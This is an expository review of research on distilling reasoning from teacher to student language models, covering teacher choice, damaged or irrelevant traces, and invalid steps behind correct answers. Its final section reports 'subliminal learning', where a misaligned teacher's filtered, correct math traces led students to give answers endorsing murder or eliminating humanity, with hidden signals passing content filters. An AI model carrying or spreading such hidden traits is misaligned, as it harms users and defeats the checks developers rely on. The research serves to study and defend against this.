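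For each student, the researchers ranked the 11 sets of traces by this ratio and compared the order with the student's scores after training. The correlation averaged 0.86, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone, 0.59 for rank alone and 0.33 for the share of traces with correct answers. The Qwen-2.5-7B student, for example, scored 52.0% after training on Qwen-3-8B's traces. It scored 47.6% with Magistral-Small's traces, which were less surprising to it, and 42.7% with GPT-OSS-20B's, which were about twice as surprising as Qwen-3-8B's.

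Each correlation rests on only 11 teachers, and the limit of 100 on the ranks was a favourable choice, since a limit of 50 lowers the correlation to 0.70. A more practical test gives better support. For each problem, a program chose the trace with the lowest ratio from 33 candidates, three from each teacher. The 3-billion-parameter student then scored 34.8%, compared with 27.9% for random choices and 34.2% with its best single teacher. Four of the five students did better with the selected traces than with any single teacher. Calculating the ratio on just 200 traces from each of six teachers was also enough to identify teachers almost as good as the best available. All the training was on mathematics, and Yang and colleagues have no theory of why this ratio should work.

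### Can the student finish the solution?

Another way to find out whether a correct solution suits a student is to show it the beginning and let it continue. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, call this prefix recovery. They reveal 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution y, have the student complete it four times at each length, and compute the share of correct results:

> R(y) = (1/12) · Σ V(f, k), over the three fractions f and the four attempts k

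V is 1 if the completed solution reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. If a student succeeds once after seeing a quarter of the solution, twice after seeing half and four times after seeing three quarters, its recovery is 7/12, or 58%.

The researchers tested three Qwen3 students on the same 1,000 solutions. They called half of these "fragile" and half "robust", depending on how the smallest student did on them beforehand:

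| Student | All 1,000 solutions | Fragile half | Robust half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 71.0% | 48.0% | 94.0% |
| 1.7B | 85.5% | 72.5% | 98.4% |
| 4B | 91.9% | 84.8% | 99.1% |

The rise from 71.0% to 91.9% comes almost entirely from the fragile half. For the smallest student, the halves differed by 66 points when it saw a quarter of the solution and by 23 points when it saw three quarters. The student could often do the final steps of a fragile solution but not the earlier ones.

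The choice of solutions exaggerates the rise. Half of them gave the smallest student trouble, so larger students had plenty of room to do better. The test also lacks a condition in which the student sees none of the solution. A 4-billion-parameter model can solve more problems without help than a smaller one, so some of its higher recovery must come from that rather than from following the teacher's reasoning.

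Li, Guo and colleagues also trained students to match the probabilities of a somewhat larger teacher. On competition mathematics, the student with 0.6 billion parameters gained 4.3 points and the 1.7-billion student gained 2.6, while the 4-billion student did not improve and the 8-billion student lost 1 point. They conclude that this kind of training helps most when many correct solutions are out of the student's reach. But they updated all the weights of the two smaller students and only a small set of added weights in the two larger ones, which could explain part of the difference.

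These experiments don't test whether training works better with solutions the student can continue. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026) tested a related idea in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*. Their teacher receives one of the student's failed attempts and writes five corrections, keeping the student's work up to the first mistake where possible. A program removes corrections with wrong answers, then picks the one whose first eight sentences after the mistake are most probable for the student.

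Choosing among correct corrections by scoring their beginnings, instead of choosing at random, raised one student's average accuracy from 76.6% to 79.0% and another's from 79.0% to 80.0%. When the program scored whole corrections, the first student reached only 77.3%. Zhu and colleagues explain that a student can easily continue once the reasoning is back on track, so the later sentences provide little evidence of whether it can make the decisive step.

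Choosing the most probable text is consistent with the Rank-Surprisal Ratio, which favours improbable text, because the two methods choose among different candidates. Every correction here starts from a mistake the student made, so it already contains something the student needs to learn. The remaining problem is to find a version the student can follow.

### Training that makes the student worse

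Kajitsuka and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the evidence for the capacity gap. They repeated the experiment by Li, Yue and colleagues with the same data and training settings, and found that training usually lowered students' scores. The original comparison therefore mostly showed which teacher lowered scores less.

The losses can be large. In a later test, a 7-billion-parameter student counted objects correctly in 82% of questions before training. After training on correct explanations from four teachers, it scored between 40% and 56%. Kajitsuka and colleagues do not identify the cause. The student may forget things it knew, or the teacher's explanations may be worse than the data the student's developers originally used.

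Too much training may also play a part. As a remedy for the weaker results, Li, Yue and colleagues mixed one long trace with every four short ones. Their 3-billion-parameter student then scored 45.9%, compared with 40.3% using only long traces and 43.4% using only short ones. Mixing large and small teachers gave a similar improvement. But Kajitsuka and colleagues found that the mixed training used larger batches, so it updated the student's weights only a tenth as often. When they gave a 7-billion-parameter student equally few updates on the large teacher's explanations alone, it did at least as well as with the mixture. The apparent benefit of mixing teachers therefore probably came from changing the student less.

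Their other main criticism is that Li, Yue and colleagues trained students only on problems that both teachers in a comparison had solved, which left 4,539 of the 7,500 problems for comparing large and small teachers. This is a sensible way to compare how well two teachers explain the same problems, but it removes much of what a stronger teacher has to offer, namely correct solutions to problems the weaker one can't solve. A developer who wants the best student would have no reason to discard those solutions.

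### A new test on 15 tasks

Kajitsuka and colleagues then looked for tasks where training was likely to help. From BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, they chose 15 tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average. They kept every correct explanation from each teacher and used only students smaller than their teachers. As before, they compared a smaller teacher with a larger one, and a teacher with short explanations with one with long traces.

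Training now helped on most tasks. Before it, the four students averaged roughly 23%, 35%, 48% and 67%. Averaging the published results for the 15 tasks gives these scores after training:

| Student | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short explanations (Qwen2.5-32B) | Long traces (QwQ-32B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.7% | 45.2% | 46.6% | 48.7% |
| 1.5B | 67.2% | 69.6% | 67.4% | 68.5% |
| 3B | 74.6% | 76.8% | 75.7% | 76.1% |
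| 7B | 78.4% | 80.2% | 82.5% | 82.9% |

The capacity gap is still visible for the smallest student, which scored 4.5 points lower with the 72-billion-parameter teacher than with the 14-billion one. The loss is modest, since either teacher raised its score by more than 20 points. The other three students did about 2 points better with the larger teacher. Long traces, which had been the bigger problem in the earlier experiment, were now slightly better for students of every size.

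Kajitsuka and colleagues also checked each task for a capacity gap, which they counted when the less capable teacher was better for the smallest students and its advantage shrank or reversed as the students got larger. Of the tasks where training helped consistently, 8 of 11 showed a gap when they compared teacher sizes, but only 2 of 10 did when they compared short and long explanations. Their conclusion that the gap "does not consistently dominate" is fair for the two comparisons together, but 8 of 11 is a good deal of evidence that very small students can learn more from a smaller teacher.

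Most of these results come from a single training run and about 100 test questions per task. The researchers repeated four tasks three times, and their conclusions about those tasks didn't change. With Gemma-2 teachers, the gap appeared on one of five tasks.

### How much of the benefit is extra data

The new test also let the researchers measure what the filter removes. The clearest case is a task where the model has to supply the missing closing brackets in a sequence. The 14-billion-parameter teacher solved 49 of the 150 training questions, and the 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 90. The filter kept only the 44 questions that both had solved.

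| Student (bracket task) | 14B teacher, all 49 | 72B teacher, all 90 | 14B teacher, shared 44 | 72B teacher, shared 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 6% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| 1.5B | 14% | 49% | 12% | 12% |
| 3B | 26% | 56% | 28% | 23% |
| 7B | 36% | 40% | 37% | 43% |

When students learned from all of the larger teacher's correct explanations, every student did better with that teacher, by 35 points in one case. When the explanations were limited to the shared questions, this advantage almost disappeared. The effect was similar but smaller on a task of sorting words alphabetically. Across all 15 tasks and four students, the larger teacher's average was half a point higher without this filter and 1.4 points lower with it, so the filter can change which teacher appears better.

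Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher helps mainly because it provides more correct data, and much less because it explains better. The first claim is well supported on the tasks where the teachers differed most. However, the filter removes the questions the weaker teacher couldn't solve, which are presumably harder. A student may benefit from their difficulty as well as their number, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

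### Choosing a teacher in practice

Kajitsuka and colleagues advise developers to check first that training improves the student. If it does, and the candidate teachers differ substantially in performance, they recommend choosing the better one. As a rough guide, the better teacher's advantage became decisive when that teacher supplied about 1.3 times as many correct examples as the weaker one.

The advice to check the untrained student applies whatever the size of the capacity gap. The advice on choosing the better teacher rests on narrower evidence, because the teachers in each comparison came from the same developer. In the grid by Yang and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B scored 17 points higher than Magistral-Small on the tests, but all five students did worse with it as their teacher. Every teacher in that grid supplied the same number of traces, so the stronger ones had no advantage in the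 amount of data. The two results are compatible because extra correct examples can make a stronger teacher the better choice, but when the amount of data is equal, the fit between the text and the student may matter more than the teacher's ability.

The claim that a very small student can learn more from a smaller teacher held up in the new test, but the broader claim that students with up to 3 billion parameters need short explanations did not, at least outside mathematics. Shorter text is also not generally easier to learn from.

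Wang and colleagues compared two versions of an 8-billion-parameter teacher with almost the same accuracy, 58.98% and 58.92%. They had trained one to be brief, which shortened its average response from 5,036 to 4,356 tokens. Using each teacher in turn, they trained a 4-billion-parameter student with their method, which distributes rewards according to the teacher's probabilities. The student reached 58.96% with the ordinary teacher and 56.88% with the brief one. Wang and colleagues suspect the brief teacher gave low ratings to intermediate steps that it could skip but the student still needed.

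## Does the student learn from what the explanation says?

A student can learn a lot from explanations that contain errors, even ones that end in a wrong answer. On hard problems, though, the student usually needs text that contains information about the problem. The main exception is small models that learned to find paths through mazes.

Researchers disagree about what such students learn. Suppose a teacher writes "2 cans of 3 balls are 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 11" for the problem about Roger's tennis balls. The student may learn the content, in this case that it should multiply the number of cans by the number of balls in each. It may instead learn the form of good reasoning, such as writing down intermediate results, checking them and trying another approach when one fails. It would then apply these habits to knowledge it already has. Or it may benefit only from the extra computation that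 comes with writing more tokens.

Researchers test this by corrupting the training explanations in a particular way and measuring how much of the benefit remains. If students learn from the content, false steps should reduce the benefit. If they learn from the form, wrong numbers should matter little and a jumbled order should matter a lot. If only length matters, text of the same length on another topic should work equally well.

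### Damaged numbers and jumbled steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on 4,618 correct reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. They then trained fresh copies of the student on damaged traces. For some versions, they changed the answers or the digits. For others, they used a second model to split each trace into steps at every point of backtracking or self-checking, then shuffled the steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other problems. They left the written-up solution after each of these traces intact.

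| Training data | Average on four mathematics tests | Change from before training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | |
| Correct traces | 66.3% | +12.1 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% | +8.9 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% | +7.8 |
| All digits random | 2.7% | −51.5 |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% | +8.1 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | +1.9 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% | −4.7 |
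| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% | −9.7 |

The paper's subtitle is "Structure, not content, is what matters!" In support of this, training only on traces with wrong answers lowered the score by 3.2 points compared with correct traces, and randomising 70% of the digits lowered it by 4.3. Shuffling every step lowered it by 10.2 and left little of the gain.

However, the table supports a weaker conclusion. Correct traces raised the score by only 12.1 points, so the 3.2 points lost with wrong answers are about a quarter of the gain. Shuffling a third of the steps lowered the score by 4.0 points, about as much as randomising most of the digits. Some of these differences are also within the range of chance. Three problems on the 30-problem AIME test account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost with wrong answers, and removing a fifth of the sentences with words such as "wait"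 lowered the score more than removing all of them.

Order and content are also hard to separate. A step such as "subtract this from the total" makes sense only after the step that finds the total, so shuffling makes true steps meaningless. Replacing steps with ones from other problems changes the content. Randomising every digit leaves the words, order and length unchanged, but a student trained on these explanations could solve almost no problems.

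The results suggest that length is not the whole explanation. Students trained on shuffled steps wrote more and used more reflection words than those trained on correct traces, but they scored lower. Over 92% of their responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

### Learning from wrong answers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested wrong answers on a larger scale. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made 16 attempts at each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which gave 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. The researchers trained several Qwen and Llama students on one set or the other and measured how much of the gain survived:

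> share of gain kept = (accuracy with wrong solutions − accuracy before training) / (accuracy with correct solutions − accuracy before training)

On mathematics tests the share was 94.7%, while Li and colleagues' student kept about 74% by the same measure. The 94.7% figure is probably more reliable, because Yu and colleagues averaged over 16 answers to each test problem. On general knowledge, science and programming, students trained on wrong solutions did about as well as the others.

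Yu and colleagues also tested students on the same problems they had trained on. A 4-billion-parameter student solved 13.1% of these before training, 36.4% after training on correct solutions, and 34.6% after training on wrong ones. A student that had memorised the wrong answers would have got worse. In another experiment, students learned as much from 500 problems with 128 attempts each as from 16,000 problems with four attempts each. Students also improved on other tests after training only on problems they could already solve at least seven times out of eight. Yu and colleagues conclude that students mainly learn to organise knowledge they already have.

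That is a reasonable conclusion for these students, but a wrong final answer doesn't make the whole solution wrong. If a teacher writes "2 cans of 3 balls are 6 balls, and 5 + 6 = 12", the student still sees the correct way to set up the problem. A student trained on such text therefore gets much more correct content than the label "wrong" suggests.

The students had also seen a lot of mathematics in their original training. Li and colleagues found that the models could do about as well on olympiad problems before fine-tuning as after it, if the earlier versions were allowed between 2 and 16 attempts and someone who knew the answers picked the best one. Much of the skill was evidently there already, and fine-tuning made it more reliable. A student that already knows how to multiply can tolerate a multiplication error in an explanation.

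Wrong solutions are most useful when correct ones are scarce. With only 512 correct solutions, adding five times as many wrong ones raised a small student's average from 20.4% to 26.4%, but the benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) also reports that students trained on unfiltered data did better than those trained on correct answers alone. It cites a 2025 experiment by Lippmann and Yang in which traces that kept the style of good reasoning but reached wrong answers helped students, though less than correct traces did.

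### Mazes with the wrong trace

To exclude earlier knowledge, researchers can train a model from random weights. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this with models of about 380 million parameters and mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The "teacher" was A\*, a standard search algorithm, rather than a language model. At each step, A\* explores the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled from the start and the estimated distance left to the goal. Each trace lists the cells in the order A\* adds them to its list of cells to explore or finishes with them, so a program can check every step.

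In one version of the training data, each maze had its own trace and its own correct path. In the "swapped" version, each maze kept its correct path but had another maze's trace. The table shows how often the models found a valid path, for one group trained on mazes without loops and another trained on cave-like mazes with open areas.

| Training data (500,000 mazes) | Same kind of maze as in training | Long corridors, few branches | Open caves |
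|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes without loops, paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Mazes without loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Mazes without loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
| Cave-like mazes, correct traces | 56.2% | 19.9% | 62.1% |
| Cave-like mazes, swapped traces | 89.1% | 29.0% | 95.4% |

The last two columns show kinds of maze the models had not trained on. None of the swapped models wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the others or much better. The gap between 10.0% and 83.3% shows that the irrelevant traces helped, and the students can't have learned from them how to search the maze in question.

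Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning. In a smaller experiment, models trained on a mixture of correct and swapped traces did worse than models trained on either kind alone. But the swapped traces also put a long text between the maze and the path, which could have let the models do more computation before giving the path. The experiment had no condition with equally long filler, so its results can't separate the effect of consistency from the effect of length.

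The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 mazes without loops. This time the traces were in English. After training on paths alone, the model solved 99.7% of familiar mazes and 78.2% of corridor mazes. It scored 98.0% and 76.6% after training with swapped traces, and 100.0% and 99.3% after training with correct ones. Both kinds of trace lowered its score on open caves, but swapped traces did so more.

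Valmeekam and colleagues consider this largely consistent with their main results, because even the model trained on swapped traces scored far above its original 1.3%. But training on paths alone explains that improvement. As they note, the model may already have been able to solve mazes and only needed to learn the answer format. Irrelevant traces added nothing for this student, while correct traces clearly helped on one unfamiliar kind of maze.

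### A problem about manatees

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, carried out a similar test with school mathematics. They used iGSM, a program that generates word problems along with a complete record of which quantities depend on which. One of its problems, in simpler wording, is this:

> Each manatee has 18 ilea. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does each salt marsh have?

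All results wrap round at 23, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. The correct trace gives each quantity a letter and works out one at a time:

> w = 18 (ilea per manatee)
>
> A = 3 + w = 21 (manatees per salt marsh)
>
> Q = A = 21 (salivary glands per manatee)
>
> m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16 (organs per manatee)
>
> z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 14 (organs per salt marsh)

The answer is 14, and the walruses don't affect it. A program checks that every letter is defined before it is used, that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the last step answers the question. Writing m = A + w would also give 16, because A and Q are both 21, but the program would reject it because the number of manatees in a marsh is not part of the number of organs in a manatee.

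The students had 124 million parameters and trained from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations (the manatee problem has five). The researchers tested them on problems with up to 23 operations, using 4,096 problems at each level. One group of students trained on correct traces and another on swapped ones. A third trained on traces whose first part was a single block of scrambled tokens and whose remainder was intact. A fourth learned to give only the answer.

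| Training data | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Whole trace scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped traces | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Answers only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

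A model that always answers 0 would score about 15%, so 17% is close to knowing nothing.

The swapped student scored 82%, lower than the 87.6% of the student that never wrote a trace. In one case, the swapped student correctly gave the number of bones in a shark after writing a trace about canned peas and canned broth. Most problems in the first column are short, and both students solved almost all of those with up to four operations, which are evidently easy enough to solve without written steps. At 15 operations both students had lost most of their accuracy, and on harder problems they did little better than always answering 0. Unlike in the maze experiment, the irrelevant traces taught this student nothing useful.

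Puduppully and colleagues think the difference between the two tasks lies in what makes a test problem unfamiliar. The unfamiliar mazes had a new layout on a grid of the same size. The harder mathematics problems needed more steps in sequence, and a model can't do them all without writing some down.

### What the scrambled text still contains

Scrambling the first 10% of sentences did not measurably hurt the student's performance, although the checking program rejected every trace the student wrote. This is weak evidence that content doesn't matter, because most of each trace was intact and the first step of a solution often only copies a number from the question, as w = 18 does in the manatee problem.

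The scrambled block also keeps its tokens, including the letters and results. In one example, the student wrote an unreadable block and then well-formed steps that used B = 13 and K = 22. It had defined neither letter in a readable sentence, but both values were correct and appeared in the block. In another, the student needed the value 19 but took from the block a 5 that belonged to a different quantity, which led to a wrong answer. These cases suggest that the students stored real intermediate results in text that neither a person nor the program could follow.

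The effect of heavier scrambling fits this interpretation. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the student still solved 74.9% of 15-operation problems, three times as many as the student that gave only answers. With everything scrambled, it did worse than the answer-only student at every level. The student can learn from partly damaged explanations, but the benefit disappears when too little of the content is usable.

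### Right answers from invalid steps

Even students trained only on correct traces wrote invalid ones. In the manatee study, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. At the hardest level, just over half of the invalid traces had correct notation and arithmetic. The program rejected them only because a step used the wrong quantity or, in a few cases, a quantity that was not in the problem.

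The maze models show the same pattern. On mazes of the difficulty they had trained on, 87.9% of correct paths came with a valid trace, compared with 51.8% on the hardest mazes, which needed longer traces than any in training.

The steps may still influence the answer. In the manatee study, 94% of valid traces at 23 operations led to a correct answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. At the same level, 377 correct answers were reached despite a step with the wrong inputs. In 234 of these cases, the wrong quantity or the result of the step happened to have the right value, and in 119 the student later multiplied the mistake by zero. Such luck is more common here than in ordinary arithmetic because there are only 23 possible values and many zeros. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the trace is valid.

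Puduppully and colleagues also found that students learn from the training traces which steps to leave out. A student trained on correct traces skips quantities it doesn't need, such as the walruses, which earlier researchers had taken as evidence of planning. But when the training traces computed every quantity in the problem, the students did too. On problems with 15 operations, only 40% of their traces contained no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after ordinary training.

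A further test used the same problem text but asked about a different quantity. Students trained on correct traces sometimes also computed the answer to the original question. On standard problems with 20 operations, 3.7% of their correct solutions contained unnecessary steps, up from 0.4%. This shows some influence of habit, but the students adapted to the new question in the other 96%.

Invalid steps also occur in larger students. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audits a medical model's reasoning step by step before and after distillation. On 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, counting only steps with a clear verdict. Distillation may raise a student's score while making its reasoning less reliable, and checking only the answers would not reveal this.

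### Room to compute

Filler can help a model that has to answer immediately, and some models have learned during training to use it. Puduppully and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models trained with repeated filler tokens did almost as well on an artificial task as with written reasoning. The task was to find three numbers in a list that add up to a given total, which a model can do by checking many combinations at the same time. Filler did not replace reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

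Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested whether longer responses are more accurate in models that already write out their reasoning. They had 25 models answer the same questions many times, then paired responses that followed the same plan but differed in length by at least 50%. For 13 reasoning models on a standard mathematics test, the longer responses were 0.5 points less accurate on average. For models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, the longer responses were about 2 points more accurate. In those models, when the longer response succeeded and the shorter one failed, the longer one tended to contain more checking.

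In a separate experiment, six models received a short solution padded with fluent but irrelevant text. Their accuracy stayed close to what it was with the short solution alone. Every model scored higher with a fuller solution of similar length than with the padded one, by 2 to 25 points. This is good evidence that a solution's content matters when a model reads it. The experiment doesn't test what the models would learn by training on padded solutions, and it doesn't show that extra computation never helps.

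Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend a more radical view. They suggest regarding a trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct solution more likely:

> P(correct solution | problem and added text) > P(correct solution | problem)

This condition doesn't require the added text to make sense to a person. They also cite their own question-answering experiments, in which Llama and Qwen students did better after training on incorrect traces with correct final answers than after training on correct traces. Kambhampati also co-wrote the maze and manatee studies, so a large part of the evidence on this side comes from one research group.

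The scrambled solutions in the manatee study are a good example of useful text that people can't read. But the condition only requires that the text helps, so it is compatible with almost any result. It doesn't explain why scrambled intermediate results help with hard mathematics problems while a readable trace about canned peas does not. Kambhampati and colleagues call the idea speculative.

### Which content helps

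A student that needs content it can use may learn more from a longer solution than from the most efficient one. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) reports that models learning to find the shortest route through a network did better when trained on systematic but roundabout traces than on optimal ones. Li and colleagues found something similar in mathematics, where fine-tuning on short solutions from a public dataset lowered their student's average score from 54.2% to 43.8%. Different authors wrote the short and long solutions, so length may not be the only cause.

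Some parts of a trace also matter more than others. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) replaced parts of finished traces with text from a model that had not had the same training. Replacing steps in the middle hardly changed the probability of the original answer, while replacing the beginning or the end lowered it. This could explain why students tolerate some damage to long traces, although the test measured confidence in an answer, not learning.

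The strongest evidence from training that an explanation's content matters comes from *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers trained students on traces from a teacher model that could see the correct answer or from one that could not, and kept everything else the same. Students scored 16.2 points lower on a mathematics test when the teacher had seen the answer. Most of the drop came from traces that stated the answer early instead of deriving it. Telling the teacher to derive the answer first recovered about two thirds of the loss.

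Even this result doesn't settle the dispute, because stating an answer before justifying it is also a bad habit that a student can copy. Training on the better traces, written without the answer, didn't measurably improve the student, which scored 95.2% before and 95.1% after. The result still matters to developers, because a filter that checks only final answers discards solutions with one slip, which can still be useful, and keeps solutions that never derive their answer, which can do serious harm. Developers can detect the second kind from a small sample of traces, before training any student. Across the eight models in the study, the habit of giving the answer early in such a sample predicted which models' traces would do the most damage.

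## What else passes from teacher to student?

A student can pick up traits of its teacher that its training text never mentions, including harmful ones. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In their best-known experiment, they told one copy of a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. Another copy, trained on those lists, became far more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect is strong mainly between models that share a base model, and researchers disagree about how it works and how easily it occurs.

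### A preference hidden in numbers

The experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers tell GPT-4.1 nano in its prompt that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher writes 30,000 continuations of short lists of numbers.
3. A program deletes every continuation that contains anything except numbers and basic punctuation, or that breaks the required format. The researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
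4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these lists, without the instructions about owls. This copy is the student.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

GPT-4.1 nano named the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% after it. Students of nine other teachers, each with a different favourite animal or tree, also shifted towards their teacher's choice. Numbers from teachers without such instructions, or with a different favourite, didn't have this effect.

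Two further tests suggest that the lists contain no clues about owls that a model could read. The model's preferences didn't change when the researchers put the same data in its prompt instead of training it on the data. Students with a different base model from their teacher didn't reliably acquire the preference either. The only exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, so their order does matter.

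### Correct reasoning from a misaligned teacher

Cloud and colleagues then used reasoning traces instead of numbers. The teacher was a misaligned version of GPT-4.1, meaning it tended to give harmful answers its developers didn't want. They made it by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on code with security flaws, which earlier work had found to cause harmful answers even on unrelated topics. They also made two control teachers, one trained on secure code and the other on the same flawed code but with prompts that asked for it for educational purposes. The teacher trained with the educational prompts stayed aligned.

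Each teacher wrote three traces for every training problem in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, for a total of 22,419 traces per teacher. The researchers deleted traces with wrong answers. They also had GPT-4.1 check each trace for signs of misalignment, such as steps that could mislead or confuse a user, and deleted those that scored below 78 out of 100 for alignment. They chose this threshold so that even borderline traces looked harmless when the researchers read them.

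The researchers then trained fresh copies of GPT-4.1 on the remaining data and asked them eight neutral questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Another model judged the answers.

| Teacher's earlier training | Traces the filters removed | Misaligned answers by its students |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | 56% | about 8% |
| Secure code | 23% | under 1% |
| Flawed code on request | 12% | under 1% |

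Some of the misaligned answers recommended murder or endorsed eliminating humanity, even though the training data contained only solutions to school problems. When the same teacher wrote number lists instead of traces, about 10% of its student's answers were misaligned.

The evidence that the signal is hidden is weaker for the traces than for the numbers. The filters removed more than half of the misaligned teacher's traces, so its text often contained errors or visible signs of misalignment, and some faint signs may have survived. The researchers also used only favourite animals and trees when they tested other base models and when they put the data in the prompt. The result is worrying for a developer whether or not the signal is hidden, because the explanations were correct, unlike the deliberately false ones that Saha and colleagues tested, and had passed a stricter filter than the usual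 check of the final answer.

### Why a small step pulls the student along

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about neural networks in general. Suppose a teacher and a student start from identical weights, and the teacher takes one very small training step on any task. If the student then takes a small training step to imitate the teacher's outputs, it also gets better at the teacher's task, even if those outputs have nothing to do with the task. The only exception is when the two changes in the weights are exactly at right angles, which is unlikely unless someone designs the task that way.

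An invented model with two weights, u and v, shows why. Its score for the word "owl" is 2u, and its score for a certain number is u + v. Both weights start at 0. The teacher learns to favour owls, which raises its u to 0.1 and so also raises its score for the number. The student then trains only to match that score. Both weights contribute equally to it, so training raises both by the same amount.

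| Two-weight model (invented) | u | v | Score for the number | Score for "owl" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Student | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The student's score for "owl" has risen half as much as the teacher's, although no one trained the student on owls. The two scores share a weight, so changing one affects the other.

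The general argument is similar. Let d be the teacher's change to the weights, and let J(x) describe how much the outputs for an input x respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about J(x)d. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its own change s satisfies

> s · d = c × average of |J(x)d|²

where c is a positive number and the average is over the training inputs. A square can't be negative, so s never points away from d. The direction d is the one that improves the teacher's performance on its task, so a student that moves partly in that direction improves too. Cloud and colleagues prove the same for the loss that language models normally use.

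The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because most of the student's training step then goes towards imitating the teacher as it was before it acquired the trait.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the experiments, in which the student takes many training steps, the researchers filter the data, and the student sees only the tokens the teacher picked. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) points out that the effect is expected when a student trains on the teacher's full probabilities, but harder to explain when it sees only the chosen tokens. The theorem makes the effect plausible but doesn't predict how strong it will be or which traits will pass.

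Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Their experiment is a more extreme version of one by Hinton and colleagues, in which the student learned to recognise 3s without seeing any. The teacher had extra outputs with no meaning, and the student was trained only to match these, on images of random noise. It still learned to classify digits, as long as it started from the same weights as the teacher. A student with different starting weights could also learn to classify digits, to a lesser extent, if it had first learned to imitate the teacher's original outputs.

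### Faithful paraphrases

Explanations consist mostly of ordinary prose. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested what such prose can pass from teacher to student. The teacher, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano instructed to love a certain animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as a software update. A second model rated how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. They also deleted any that contained words connected with the animal. The student, another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on the remaining paraphrases. For comparison, other copies trained on paraphrases by a teacher without a favourite animal.

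The student of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison student did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and only 2 to 4 points for elephants, wolves and owls. The result for owls could be due to chance.

The researchers then had the teachers paraphrase sentences that contradicted their preference, such as one that called dolphins vicious bullies. The students still shifted towards the teacher's favourite, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. A third model classified fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases as having softened the criticism.

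This second result is less surprising than it sounds. Students trained on hostile sentences from a neutral teacher didn't like the animal any less, so the hidden signal had little influence from the content to overcome. Gisler and colleagues note that a task that requires the model to express opinions might be a harder test.

### Skills and related traits

A student can even acquire a skill in this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model, the teacher, to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, which it did correctly more than 95% of the time. The teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed anything related to counting letters or spelling. After training on these answers, a student from the same base model improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. Accuracy reached 59.8% when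 the researchers trained only the attention part of the network in both teacher and student. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%.

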